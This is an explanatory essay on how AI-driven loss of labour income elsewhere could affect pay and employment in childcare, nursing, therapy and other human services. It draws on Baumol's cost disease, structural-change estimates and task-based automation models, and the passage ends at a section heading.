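# Care and interpersonal jobs when AI cuts labour income elsewhere

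## What protects a job from automation, and who pays for it

Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) and work often assume that employment in human services, such as nursing, childcare, teaching, therapy and hospitality, will hold up or even grow while software takes over office work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes investors and economists who expect much of the money that automation saves to go to human services. They think people with more to spend will want things that appeal because of their human qualities.

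That expectation holds only if machines do not take over the work and customers still have the money to buy it.

Childcare workers can lose their jobs because of AI even though no machine can dress, feed and comfort a room of two-year-olds. At a nursery near a business district, the parents process insurance claims, keep accounts and draft contracts, and they pay the fees out of their salaries. If AI takes over the parents' work, some families can no longer afford the nursery, and some no longer need it because a parent without a job can look after the child at home.

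### Why machines do not take some jobs

An automation-resistant occupation is one that machines cannot yet do at an acceptable cost and quality, that customers prefer a person to do, or that the law requires a person to do. Tawil names all three as obstacles to full automation, citing the difficulty of robotics, a continuing preference for humans in certain roles, and regulations that protect licensed professionals. All three can weaken, but in different ways.

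Technical difficulty can protect a job because machines cost too much as well as because they can't do the work. A robot that could mind toddlers for $200 an hour would not replace a worker paid $20 an hour. Reliability matters too. Tawil reports the argument that a system that works 99 per cent of the time may still need a person to check all of its output, and there is less room for error in a nursery than in most offices. This protection weakens as machines become cheaper and more reliable, but unevenly, even within a single occupation. A therapist who sees clients by video has already given up the protection of physical presence that a hospital nurse still has. Tawil adds that rapid progress could extend automation to physical and social work.

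Unlike technical difficulty, customers' preference for a person can protect a job even after a machine can do the task perfectly. Economists use the term human-intrinsic good for a good or service that people value partly because a person provides it, and the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas calls the sector that supplies such goods the relational sector. If a session with a human therapist costs $150 and an adequate automated one costs $10, the client has to value the human session at least $140 more to choose it. A client whose salary halves may still prefer the human but cancel anyway. Protection based on preference therefore depends more on customers' incomes than protection based on technical difficulty, where customers have no cheap machine to switch to. Tastes may also change as people get used to machines, so experiments on the preference for people are limited evidence about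 the long run.

Legal and professional rules last as long as legislators and professional bodies keep them, and their effect on employment depends on what they require. A rule that a licensed professional must approve a decision protects only the task of approval, and one professional with good software may be able to approve the work of ten. Tawil similarly argues that human lawyers may well remain while law firms hire far fewer juniors. A minimum ratio of staff to children protects jobs more strongly because it sets the minimum number of workers a nursery needs for the children enrolled. But it doesn't guarantee enrolment, and it stops nurseries from offering cheaper places with fewer staff when parents' incomes fall. The rule can therefore protect workers from automation while making the loss of customers worse.

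### Jobs, wages and shares of income

People who call an occupation "protected" may mean that the number of jobs holds up, that the real wage (what the pay will buy) holds up, or that its workers keep their share of national income. One of these can hold up while another falls.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economist David Autor and the innovation researcher Neil Thompson compare two American clerical occupations that looked equally doomed when computers arrived some 40 years ago. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their employment grew by 175 per cent.

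Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on who can do a job and what it pays depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software removed filing and simple arithmetic but left the hard reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could earn more. Scanners and stock systems removed the tracking and pricing that had required training, so almost anyone could do the remaining work. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, they find that an increase of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required was associated with an 18 per cent rise in its wages.

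The share of income needs one more step. An occupation's share is its wage bill divided by national income:

share = (number of workers × average pay) ÷ national income

The number of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while pay per head rose by 39 per cent, so their total wage bill shrank by about 5 per cent. The American economy grew a great deal over the same period, so the occupation's share of it fell. The inventory clerks' wage bill grew by a factor of about 2.4, although their pay per head fell.

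Childcare could follow a path that neither pair of figures shows. Suppose AI doubles national income, while the number of childcare workers and their real wage each rise by 10 per cent. Childcare wages would fall by about 40 per cent as a share of national income (1.1 × 1.1 ÷ 2 is roughly 0.6), though each worker could buy more than before. If large numbers of former office workers applied for nursery jobs, employment might rise while wages fell, as with the inventory clerks, even though nursery work itself had not changed. Economists call this pressure on pay crowding.

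Headcounts can also mislead by hiding cuts in hours. A nursery that halves the hours of its ten workers still has ten jobs. Real wages depend on the prices of what workers buy, so if AI makes software and legal advice nearly free, someone who spends most of their pay on rent and food gains little.

### The economic terms

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes mostly to owners, meaning here households that live mainly on income from capital, which includes AI systems and the firms that run them. If the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, national income has to grow by half to keep total wages the same. Total wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls, if national income grows fast enough.

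The *marginal propensity to consume* (MPC) is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose automation moves $100 of income from office workers, who would have spent $90 of it, to owners, who spend $40. Consumer spending falls by $50, and so does total spending unless, for example, firms invest more or the government spends more.

*Income elasticity* is the percentage change in demand for a good when income rises by one per cent. If parents whose income falls by 10 per cent cut their childcare spending by 15 per cent, the elasticity is 1.5; a 5 per cent cut would make it 0.5. A sector with an elasticity above one grows faster than its customers' incomes when they rise and shrinks faster when they fall. Economists usually estimate elasticity from ordinary differences in income, so their estimates may not hold when a household loses a whole salary.

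Two goods are *substitutes* if people use one in place of the other, and *complements* if they use them together. An AI tutor and a human tutor may be substitutes. Paid childcare has a non-technological substitute, the parent's own time, and is a complement to the parent's job. Layoffs among parents therefore reduce demand for childcare in two ways, because parents have less income to pay for it and less need for it. Unpaid care is similarly a substitute for paid long-term care, the help with daily life that frail or disabled people need. Penn LDI (2025), the University of Pennsylvania's institute of health economics, estimates that unpaid carers provide about 75 per cent of all long-term care in the United States. Families with little money but more time can provide care themselves instead of hiring help, though not every relative can give skilled care.

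The nursery example so far covers only the effect of the parents' lost salaries. A *general equilibrium* analysis, in which wages, prices, incomes and spending in all markets adjust to one another, would also include who receives the money that the parents' employers save, what those people buy, how far prices fall, and what wage the childcare worker could get elsewhere.

### Who pays for human services

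The parents' salaries matter so much in the nursery because the parents pay its fees. A hospital nurse's wages come from other sources, which vary by country.

*Key Facts About Hospitals*, from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, shows who pays for hospital care in the United States, and the Congressional Research Service's *Who Pays for Long-Term Services and Supports?* (2025) shows who pays for long-term care. The French figures come from two 2025 publications by DREES, the health ministry's statistics office. *Les soins hospitaliers* covers hospitals, and *La dépense courante de santé au sens international et son financement* covers long-term care. Medicare is the American federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, is for people with low incomes.

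| Service | Country | Households, directly | Insurers outside social security | Government and social security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | US, 2023 | 3% | 37% | Medicare 25%, Medicaid 19%, plus smaller programmes |
| Hospital care | France, 2024 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 93.9% |
| Long-term care | US, 2023 | 14.4% | 8.7% | 69.4% |
| Long-term care | France, 2024 | 26.5% | 0.2% | 73.3% |
| Therapy | US | A major payer | A major payer | Medicare and Medicaid, both major payers |
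| Therapy | France | Above the 7.8% average for medical care | Part of the rest | Part of the rest |
| Childcare | US | Most of it, as fees | Little or nothing | Subsidies for some poorer families |
| Childcare | France | Fees that rise with income | Little or nothing | Most of the cost of public nurseries |
| Schooling | Both | Mainly fees at private schools | Nothing | Nearly all the cost of public schools |
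| Personal services, such as hairdressing | Both | Nearly all | Nothing | Very little |

The long-term care rows are only roughly comparable. The American total includes some rehabilitation after a hospital stay as well as housework and meal preparation, which the French total leaves out. Another 7.5 per cent of the American total comes from other private sources, largely philanthropy.

It is hard to tell exactly who pays for therapy in either country. *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*, from the US federal agency CMS, groups mental-health practitioners with physical therapists, optometrists and chiropractors, so the American entry in the table covers the whole group. In France, households pay a larger share of the cost of psychologists and some similar professions than of other medical care, according to DREES's *Les révisions de l'édition 2025 des comptes de la santé* (2025).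 That market has been growing quickly. Psychologists accounted for 11.7 per cent of French spending on allied health care outside nursing in 2024, according to DREES's *Les soins des auxiliaires médicaux hors soins infirmiers* (2025).

Lost salaries could threaten American hospital jobs even though patients pay only 3 per cent of hospital bills directly, because households also supply some of the money that insurers and other payers spend. *National health expenditures, 2024* (Hardiman, 2026), an analysis for the American Medical Association, separates the final payer, such as an insurer, from the sponsor, who originally provided the money. Out-of-pocket payments made up only 10.5 per cent of all American health spending in 2024, but households sponsored 27.6 per cent and private businesses 18.3 per cent.

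Much of insurers' money comes through people's jobs. The average premium for an employer's family plan was $26,993 in 2025, of which workers paid $6,850 (Godwin, Levinson and Neuman, 2026, *Hospital Spending Accounted for 40% of the Growth in National Health Spending*). A laid-off worker can lose the employer's contribution of about $20,000 along with the salary. In 2020, during the pandemic, private-insurance spending rose by only 0.4 per cent, which Hardiman attributes to job losses, while Medicaid spending grew by more than 9 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, helped by extra federal money. Patients also put off treatment in 2020, so layoffs explain only part of the slow growth in private-insurance spending.

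Americans who need long-term care and have no other cover pay for themselves until they have run down their income and assets far enough to qualify for Medicaid, according to the Congressional Research Service. A care home may therefore keep residents who become poor, with Medicaid paying instead. Nurseries have much less public funding to replace fees that parents can no longer afford.

France relies less on employers' insurance plans. Social security paid 92.8 per cent of hospital costs in 2024, according to DREES's *La part des établissements de santé dans la consommation de soins* (2026), and households' share of long-term care costs fell from 31.1 per cent in 2014 to 26.5 per cent in 2024. With public payment, a nurse's salary doesn't depend directly on what patients earn. But French social security raises much of its revenue from wages, so how much protection this gives depends on what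 the government can tax once wages shrink.

### Poorer customers or less spending

Two different events could empty the nursery, and arguments about AI and jobs often run them together.

In one case, the parents become poor, while the firms that replaced them make larger profits and their owners become rich. If the owners spend or invest all of the gain, total spending holds steady, but it buys different things, and the childcare worker's prospects now depend on what the owners want. A household with ten times the income does not have ten times as many children, though it may well pay for a nanny, a private tutor and many restaurant meals. Demand for human services as a whole could therefore hold up even as nurseries in business districts close.

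In the other case, total spending falls. Owners save much of what they gain, nobody borrows those savings to spend or invest, and no government makes up the difference. The nursery loses its clients, but so do the car dealer and the restaurant, whose staff then cut their own spending. A large, lasting fall in spending, with nothing to replace the lost wages, is a demand collapse. Such a collapse drives the Citrini scenario, a much-discussed story in which white-collar layoffs cause more layoffs.

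Tawil says a key dispute is over where the extra income goes. The people Tawil calls "the alarmed" expect AI companies and the firms that adopt AI to put much of it into research, data centres and further automation. The optimists expect it to reach therapists, trainers, builders and hotels. The outcome the alarmed expect would be bad for childcare workers, but it would not by itself amount to a collapse in demand, because money spent on a data centre still goes to the people who build it. Such purchases could keep total spending high for years while very little of the money reached nurseries.

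## Baumol's cost disease and the condition it rests on

Much of the confidence in care work rests on the American economist William Baumol's explanation of how pay can keep rising in a job that never becomes more productive. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) tried to explain why the budgets of big cities kept growing, even under reforming mayors who looked for waste. He traced the growth to services such as teaching, policing and hospital care, which make up most of what cities pay for. Staff in these services get through about as much work in an hour as their predecessors did, but employers elsewhere keep raising wages, and a city that doesn't match them loses its staff.

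Economists call the resulting rise in the relative cost of services the Baumol effect, or cost disease. Customers pay more and care workers earn more, but the pay rise depends on other employers wanting to hire the same workers.

### Why care becomes dearer

Baumol divides the economy into a sector where output per hour grows steadily and a sector where it hardly grows. The difference depends on whether customers are buying the labour itself or only what it produces. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours went into it. In teaching, the hours are a large part of what the customer gets, so people regard a class of 50 as worse teaching rather than a gain in efficiency. Similarly, a half-hour horn quintet takes five players two and a half hours of work in total, and few listeners would want it performed with less.

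Call the two sectors goods and care. Baumol makes three simplifying assumptions: labour is the only cost, both sectors pay the same wage, and that wage grows as fast as output per worker in goods. If the growth rate is *r* and *t* is the number of years, then:

cost of a unit of care = W·e^(rt) ÷ a

cost of a unit of goods = W·e^(rt) ÷ (b·e^(rt)) = W ÷ b

Here W is the starting wage, a is what a care worker produces, and b is what a goods worker produces at the start. Higher productivity offsets the higher wage in goods, so the cost stays constant, but nothing offsets it in care, so the cost there rises without limit.

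The number of people who work in care depends on how customers respond as its price rises. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. There are 100 workers, labour is the only input, each care worker provides one unit of care, and people always consume goods and care in equal quantities.

| Goods per goods worker | Share of workers in care | Units of each produced | Wage, and price of a unit of care, in goods |
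|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 80 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 90 | 9 |

When each goods worker can make four units, 20 workers make 80 units and the other 80 provide 80 units of care. In general, if each goods worker makes A units, care's share of employment is A ÷ (1 + A).

By the last row care workers earn nine times as many goods as before for the same work, but they are less than nine times better off because they also buy care. A basket of one unit of goods and one unit of care costs 2 units of goods in the first row and 10 in the last, so a wage that once bought half of the basket now buys nine-tenths of it. The economy can never produce more than 100 baskets, however productive the goods workers become, which is why Baumol expected growth to slow towards zero in an economy that kept goods and care in fixed proportions.

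Suppose instead that people always spend half their income on care, whatever its price. Half the workers then stay in care permanently, and in the last row the economy produces 50 units of care and 450 of goods. The wage still rises to nine, because in Baumol's model competition for workers sets care pay. Customers' tastes determine how many care jobs there are.

Baumol expected families to go on paying for college, because many attractive jobs had come to require a degree. He expected haute cuisine and made-to-measure clothes to shrink to a luxury trade, and thought theatres might need donations. He also expected amateurs to take over part of the work in crafts and music, as relatives already do in care.

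### When goods producers stop hiring

A nursery in the last row has to pay nine because its staff could earn nine making goods. Baumol calls the assumption that wages move together "far more important" than the assumption that labour is the only cost. He defends it on the grounds that workers can move, so pay in one activity may lag for a while, but not indefinitely unless the activity is dying out. The only way he sees around this is for someone to seal off the labour market in the lagging services and hold wages there constant, which he considers most unlikely.

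AI could have much the same effect by reducing what other employers are willing to pay. A nursery worker could still apply for a job in a factory or an insurance office, but employers there would have no reason to offer one at the old wage.

A fall in the number of goods jobs is not enough to cause this. In the last row, goods firms employ only 10 people out of 100, yet care pay holds up because one more goods worker would still add nine units of output, and a firm would pay up to nine to hire one. If a machine could do that worker's job for two units, no firm would pay a person more than two. Measured output per remaining worker may be very high even though the wage a care worker could earn elsewhere has dropped from nine to two. Baumol's model cannot represent this case because it ignores every cost except labour, so everything the goods sector earns goes to its workers.

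Care pay would not necessarily fall to two. It would depend on how much customers spend and how many people want the work. If labour is still the only cost of care:

average care pay = spending on care ÷ number of care workers

In the last row of the illustration, customers spend the equivalent of 810 goods on care, and 90 care workers earn nine each. If the 10 displaced goods workers move into care and spending stays the same, pay falls to 8.1. If spending also halves because many of the customers were wage earners, pay falls to about 4. If spending instead rises to 1,200 because the machines' owners want a great deal of human attention, pay rises to 12. The goods wage of two has become a floor for care pay, and anything above it depends on how much customers spend.

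Competition for care workers doesn't have to come from the sectors that AI transforms. Rising pay for builders or electricians would also raise care pay, provided enough care workers could move into those jobs. AI that helps office workers do more would raise care pay through Baumol's mechanism too, as long as firms still want to hire them. The mechanism weakens when machines replace workers across so much of the economy that too few employers are left to compete for the rest.

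In that case, other employers compete less for care workers, and customers have less wage income to spend on care. All income in Baumol's model is wages, so the pay rise that makes care more expensive also gives customers the money to buy it. Baumol later argued that a society can afford its more expensive services because it is growing more productive, but this applies to the society as a whole, and a particular family may still be unable to afford them. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 article that defends the model, discusses what could be done for poorer people who can no longer afford some personal services as incomes become more unequal.

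### How the predictions have fared

The broadest test of Baumol's predictions is William Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), which used data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. In sectors with slow productivity growth, relative prices clearly rose. Real output, meaning the volume produced, fell relative to other sectors.

The model predicts the price result. The output result means that the equal-quantities illustration is too favourable to care work, since customers bought relatively less of the stagnant services as they became more expensive. Several of those services still took a growing share of employment or of the value of output, which can happen when the price rises by more than the volume falls.

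Hartwig, who applied Nordhaus's tests to Japanese industries, points out that some of the "diseases" are assumptions of Baumol's model and others follow from those assumptions. The distinction matters for AI. Between 1948 and 2001, employers in the progressive American industries still needed workers and bid for them, so Nordhaus's price and output results show what happens when Baumol's wage condition holds, but not how care pay would change without it.

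### Dearer services or richer customers

Service employment can grow through a price effect or an income effect. In the price effect, services become more expensive and customers cut back by proportionately less than the price rises, so services take a larger share of spending and workers. In the income effect, people who get richer want proportionately more services even if prices don't change. The price effect depends on employers competing for workers. If AI weakens that competition, growth in care jobs has to rely on the income effect, which requires customers to have more money.

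Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, set out to measure the two effects separately. Their main data cover employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries since the Second World War, from Ghana to the United States, with an average of about 42 years of observations per country. They also use household spending surveys in the United States and India.

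Separating the effects requires a demand system, a set of equations that describe how people divide their spending at given prices and incomes. Some earlier systems assumed that income effects fade as countries grow rich, which limits how much of the long-run shift income can explain. Comin and colleagues chose one in which the effects can persist at any level of income. In simplified form, their equation for services is:

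log(service jobs ÷ manufacturing jobs) = (1 − σ) × log(relative price of services) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) × log(real consumption) + a constant for each country

The first term is the price effect. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people switch between services and manufactured goods when relative prices change. If σ is below one, people don't switch much, so spending on services rises when their relative price rises. The second term is the income effect. If ε is above one, demand shifts from manufactured goods to services as people consume more.

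Across all 39 countries, they estimate σ at 0.57 and ε at 1.17. With that σ, a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of services reduces the relative quantity people buy by about 5 per cent and raises relative spending on them by about 4 per cent.

To compare the price and income effects, Comin and colleagues put each country's actual prices and consumption into the equation and calculated how much of the predicted change over time came from each term. Prices accounted for 27 per cent of the change for services relative to manufacturing, and income for the other 73 per cent. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, prices accounted for only 2 per cent. They therefore conclude that income effects explain over 73 per cent of the shift in employment within countries. The often-repeated figure of over 75 per cent comes from their 2019 draft. In the abstract of the published article, they write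 only "the bulk".

These are percentages of the variation the model predicts, which is 57 per cent of the actual variation in the ratio of service to manufacturing jobs. The price effect was larger in the richer countries of the OECD, at 36 per cent. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data and a different demand system, had found that prices and incomes mattered about equally. When Comin and colleagues ran both systems on artificial data, the share attributed to prices was four times as large with Boppart's kind as with their own. But they had generated the data with their own model, so the exercise shows that the choice of equations can greatly change the result, but doesn't settle which equations describe real people better.

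Their services category is also much wider than human services. In the American survey, it includes housing, utilities and television subscriptions alongside health care and restaurant meals, so a strong income effect for services could come partly from people renting bigger flats.

The income effect on services also weakens as a country gets richer, because services already take up most of its spending. Comin and colleagues calculate that in 2000 a 1 per cent rise in total spending raised spending on services by 1.29 per cent in Tanzania but by only 1.04 per cent in the Netherlands. If AI made a rich country much richer, its spending on services might therefore grow only slightly faster than its total spending.

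### When the gains go to a few people

Even those elasticities describe periods when income growth reached much of the population. Comin and colleagues' growth model treats all households in a country as identical. They show that their equations still hold approximately when households differ, if the logarithm of spending is symmetrically distributed. It would not be if a few owners gained enormously while wages stagnated or fell for a large population. *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2025) also uses the single-household assumption, which is common in this field.

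The difference can be large. Suppose 100 households each earn and spend $50,000 a year, including $30,000 on services, and their total income then doubles. Comin and colleagues estimate that the average American household's spending on services rises by 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its total spending. At that rate, if every household's income and spending double, each spends about $69,000 on services, for a total of about $6.9 million.

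If the same $5 million gain goes to one household that owns the machines, the other 99 still spend $30,000 each on services, just under $3 million in all. For total spending on services to reach $6.9 million, the owner would have to spend about $3.9 million of a $5.05 million income on them. An owner who saved half of that income would have about $2.5 million to spend on everything.

The estimate of 1.2 isn't enough to predict what the owner would do, because it relates spending on services to total spending, which excludes savings, and it comes from households that are far less rich. A prediction would require data on what people at different incomes buy, like the data the economist Joachim Hubmer has studied. The illustration also assumes that the other 99 households' wages don't change. If AI cut those wages, the income effect would reduce demand from most of a nursery's customers, even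 as average income rose.

### Differences within services

Baumol's model puts every service in the lagging sector, but productivity has grown quickly in some services, such as air transport. CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown* therefore divides services into those whose productivity grows faster than the service average and those whose productivity grows more slowly.

Most human services fall in the slow group. In a 2017 presentation, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi reported that productivity in American education grew by between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent a year, while it fell slightly in health and social work and by up to 1 per cent a year in hotels and restaurants. The declines are somewhat doubtful, because statisticians find it hard to measure improvements in services such as teaching and treatment. The three also estimated that the shift towards slow sectors has held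 back productivity growth across the American economy, which would have been 2.44 per cent a year with the 1947 mix of industries, against 1.72 per cent with the 2010 mix.

The equal-quantities illustration suggests that the slow services will eventually employ almost everyone. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2024), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, tested that idea with a model fitted to the postwar United States. They found that broad categories of services are substitutes for one another. When a slow service becomes more expensive, customers switch so much of their spending to other services that its share of spending falls. They conclude that the slow services do not take over the economy and that cost disease will be milder in future than it has been.

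A milder cost disease is good for overall growth, but less so for anyone counting on care to absorb displaced workers. The finding that it is milder is also partly specific to the United States. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag on productivity growth to fade quickly there but not in Europe, where certain stagnant services have expanded a great deal. Slow productivity growth alone evidently doesn't determine how many people a service employs.

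All these forecasts assume that substitution will be as easy as it was in the past, and AI could change that. Coey (2025) argues that the more expensive a service with lagging productivity becomes, the more there is to gain from inventing a substitute. Baumol used live music as the extreme example of a service that can't become more productive, but he also noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for it. AI tutors and therapists could similarly substitute for human ones, though Coey allows that some customers will accept only a human.

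## Wages in human services when machines do most other work: general-equilibrium models

In Baumol's model, care workers get pay rises because goods producers keep trying to hire them. In newer models, machines can weaken that demand. Most of these models assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. A former claims clerk can then always find work at a nursery by accepting low enough pay, so the damage from automation appears as lower wages instead of unemployment. Actual wages are slow to fall, and total spending can drop, but the assumption helps isolate what care work would pay once the labour market had adjusted.

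### Tasks that move from people to machines

Much of this research builds on a task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. In their model, output comes from many tasks, and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less.

Automating a task affects wages in two ways. The people who did it now compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes pay down (the displacement effect). But automation also lowers firms' costs, so firms expand, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people (the productivity effect). A nursery would have more applicants for its jobs, and its customers would pay less for almost everything else.

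Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out a simple version in which all tasks matter equally. If markets are competitive, their set-up implies:

labour share = (1 − b) × w^(1−σ) ÷ [b × r^(1−σ) + (1 − b) × w^(1−σ)]

In this formula, b is the fraction of tasks that machines do, w is the cost of a unit of work by a person, and r is the cost of a unit by machine. The elasticity of substitution, σ, here applies to tasks instead of goods and services. If σ is one, the labour share is 1 − b, the fraction of tasks that people still do. If σ is below one, tasks don't replace one another easily, and the more expensive human tasks take a share of income larger than 1 − b, as in Baumol's model.

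The invented figures below use a σ of 0.5.

| Machines per worker | Tasks done by machines | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 16 | 80% | 12.5 | 6.25 | 50% |

The average wage is output per worker times the labour share. Between the first two rows, output per worker rises by a quarter and the labour share falls by a fifth, so the wage stays the same. In the third row, people work only in the last fifth of the tasks, four machines per worker do the rest, and the wage drops to 1. With four times as many machines, the same degree of automation gives a wage of 6.25. If care is one of the remaining tasks, care workers are paid very differently for the same job in these last two cases.

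*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which automation always raises output per worker, but real wages rise only if AI complements labour. Growth in output per worker exceeds growth in real wages by the fall in the labour share.

Wages may also rise first and fall later. Trammell and Korinek report a calibrated model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which this happens as machines take over the last tasks. They consider the early rise robust, but versions of the model with quite different wages after full automation fit the same data.

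The third part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's account is new tasks, which raise the fraction of tasks that people do and so lower b. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite an estimate that 63.5 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. New work also tends to pay well because few people have the expertise for it, according to *What makes new work different from more work?*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of research by Autor and three co-authors. New work could raise care pay through the Baumol effect even if none of it were in care.

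Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, objects that the task model assumes only people can create new tasks, although AI now invents products too. But who invents a task seems to matter less than who can do it more cheaply. Trammell and Korinek make the more damaging point that human abilities are finite, so once machines have all of them, they can do any new task a person could.

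New tasks have not protected everyone's pay. Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021) reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to relative wage declines among workers who specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This estimate is about groups' wages relative to one another, so it doesn't show that automation lowered the average wage.

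### Pay after machines can do everything

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which new tasks no longer help workers. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work or its price keeps rising. Possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He calls work accessory if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount and price of that work stay limited. The arts, hospitality and fine dining may belong here. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but some accessory work may still be done entirely by people.

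Output then becomes a simple sum:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, and A is what one unit of it produces. H is the human contribution, measured in equivalent units of computing power. A worker who saves the economy ten units of computing power earns 10A. The labour share is H ÷ (Q + H). If Q and H start out equal and H stays fixed, labour's share of income falls from half to about 0.1 per cent after Q doubles ten times.

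The starting point may be very different. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as the human brain and a brain performs 10^15 computations per second. They estimate that this capacity doubles every ten months. At that rate, it would take about eight years to match the brains of eight billion people, or about 16 years using Restrepo's highest estimate of the brain's computing power, which is a thousand times larger. More efficient software would shorten these times. Even so, the labour share in this model would not fall to zero as soon as AGI arrived.

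Restrepo names care work, hospitality and therapy as work that machines might leave to people, because imitating human warmth could take an enormous amount of computing power. The cost of automating this work would set a high ceiling on its pay, but workers could earn less. If an automated nanny cost $50 an hour, human nannies could earn $20 or $45, depending on how many people wanted the work, but never more than $50, even after national income had doubled ten times. Restrepo expects work that stays human to pay less than its ceiling, because a plentiful supply of workers is the reason nobody automates it.

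Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI. If 1 per cent of workers left to set up a zone without AI, they could produce there what they produced before AGI. If competitive markets already get the most out of the economy's resources, this move can't raise total output, so these workers must already earn at least as much in the AI economy as they would produce in the zone. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if AI uses up a limited resource that workers also need. It also relies on a pre-AGI economy that produces everything with labour alone, whereas nurses who left for such a zone would need a hospital, and their patients would need food grown on land.

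Care workers' pay could also rise a long way before it falls. If the main obstacle to automation is inventing the technology, and computing power is already plentiful, workers whose work is automated last can for a time earn far more than the cost of the computing power that later replaces them. If computing power is scarce instead, wages adjust more gradually.

The assumption that enough computing power can replace any worker is doubtful for human-intrinsic goods. Restrepo defends it by imagining an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the client perfectly. Few clients might then insist on a person. But a parent may want a child to grow up among people however good the machine is. If no amount of computing power could satisfy such customers, and they kept wanting more human care as they grew richer, care would become a bottleneck and care workers' pay would rise without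 limit.

### Why some models predict higher wages

The supply of capital matters most in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026), which assumes competition and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). The paper proves that, under these assumptions, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation that lowers the share raises wages. In the task model's invented figures, wages peak at a labour share of about 72 per cent with four machines per worker and about 62 per cent with sixteen.

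Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. In the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent, would raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

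These estimates deserve less confidence than the theorem, because they depend on the unit in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. They assume that automation changes the labour share without changing a separate term for overall efficiency. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, close to their American estimate of 0.92, their formula for the percentage change in wages when the labour share rises by 1 per cent reduces to:

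1 − λ × ln(k)

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour of work. With a labour share of 0.6 and, say, $250 of capital per hour, the result is about −2.3, so a lower labour share raises wages. If the same capital is written as 0.25 thousand dollars, the result is about +1.8, and a lower labour share reduces wages. The theorem shows that wages can rise as the labour share falls, but the estimates are weak evidence that AI will have this effect.

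Trammell and Korinek put more weight on how closely machines substitute for people. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers' skills differ from those of existing workers, existing workers gain as a group, although some who compete directly with the newcomers may lose. Care workers would be among those who gain if robots were good at accountancy but bad at looking after small children. If robots have exactly the same skills as people, the gain disappears.

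Wages can fall because a growing number of machines has to share land and other natural resources. In Trammell and Korinek's model, when technology improves only the machines and natural resources receive 5 per cent of income, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20. *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing since 1970. These estimates are only slightly reassuring for workers, because they are based on machines that couldn't do most human jobs.

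Wages can also fall without a shortage of land. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector that uses only robots and another where people work with equipment. As robots improve, investors move money from equipment to robots, which in care could mean fewer hoists and hospital beds per nurse. If a third of the income in the sector that employs people goes to capital, making robots four times as productive halves the wage, unless technology in that sector improves too.

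Korinek and Juelfs study the extreme case, in which machines keep getting cheaper, lowering the most a worker can earn, possibly below what a person needs to survive. The fall could be rapid. If replacing a worker in the most difficult job costs $1 billion today and that cost halves every two years, it would fall to $1,000 in about 40 years.

Having some jobs that only people can do isn't enough to keep wages up. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one person to switch on the machines every morning. That person is indispensable, but another worker would add almost nothing to output, so the market wage can still fall below subsistence.

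Jobs that customers reserve for people, such as those of priests and judges, have been called "nostalgic". They survive as long as customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person, and have enough income, from work or capital, to pay for human services. Wages stay above subsistence only if there are enough of these jobs.

### Who does the saving

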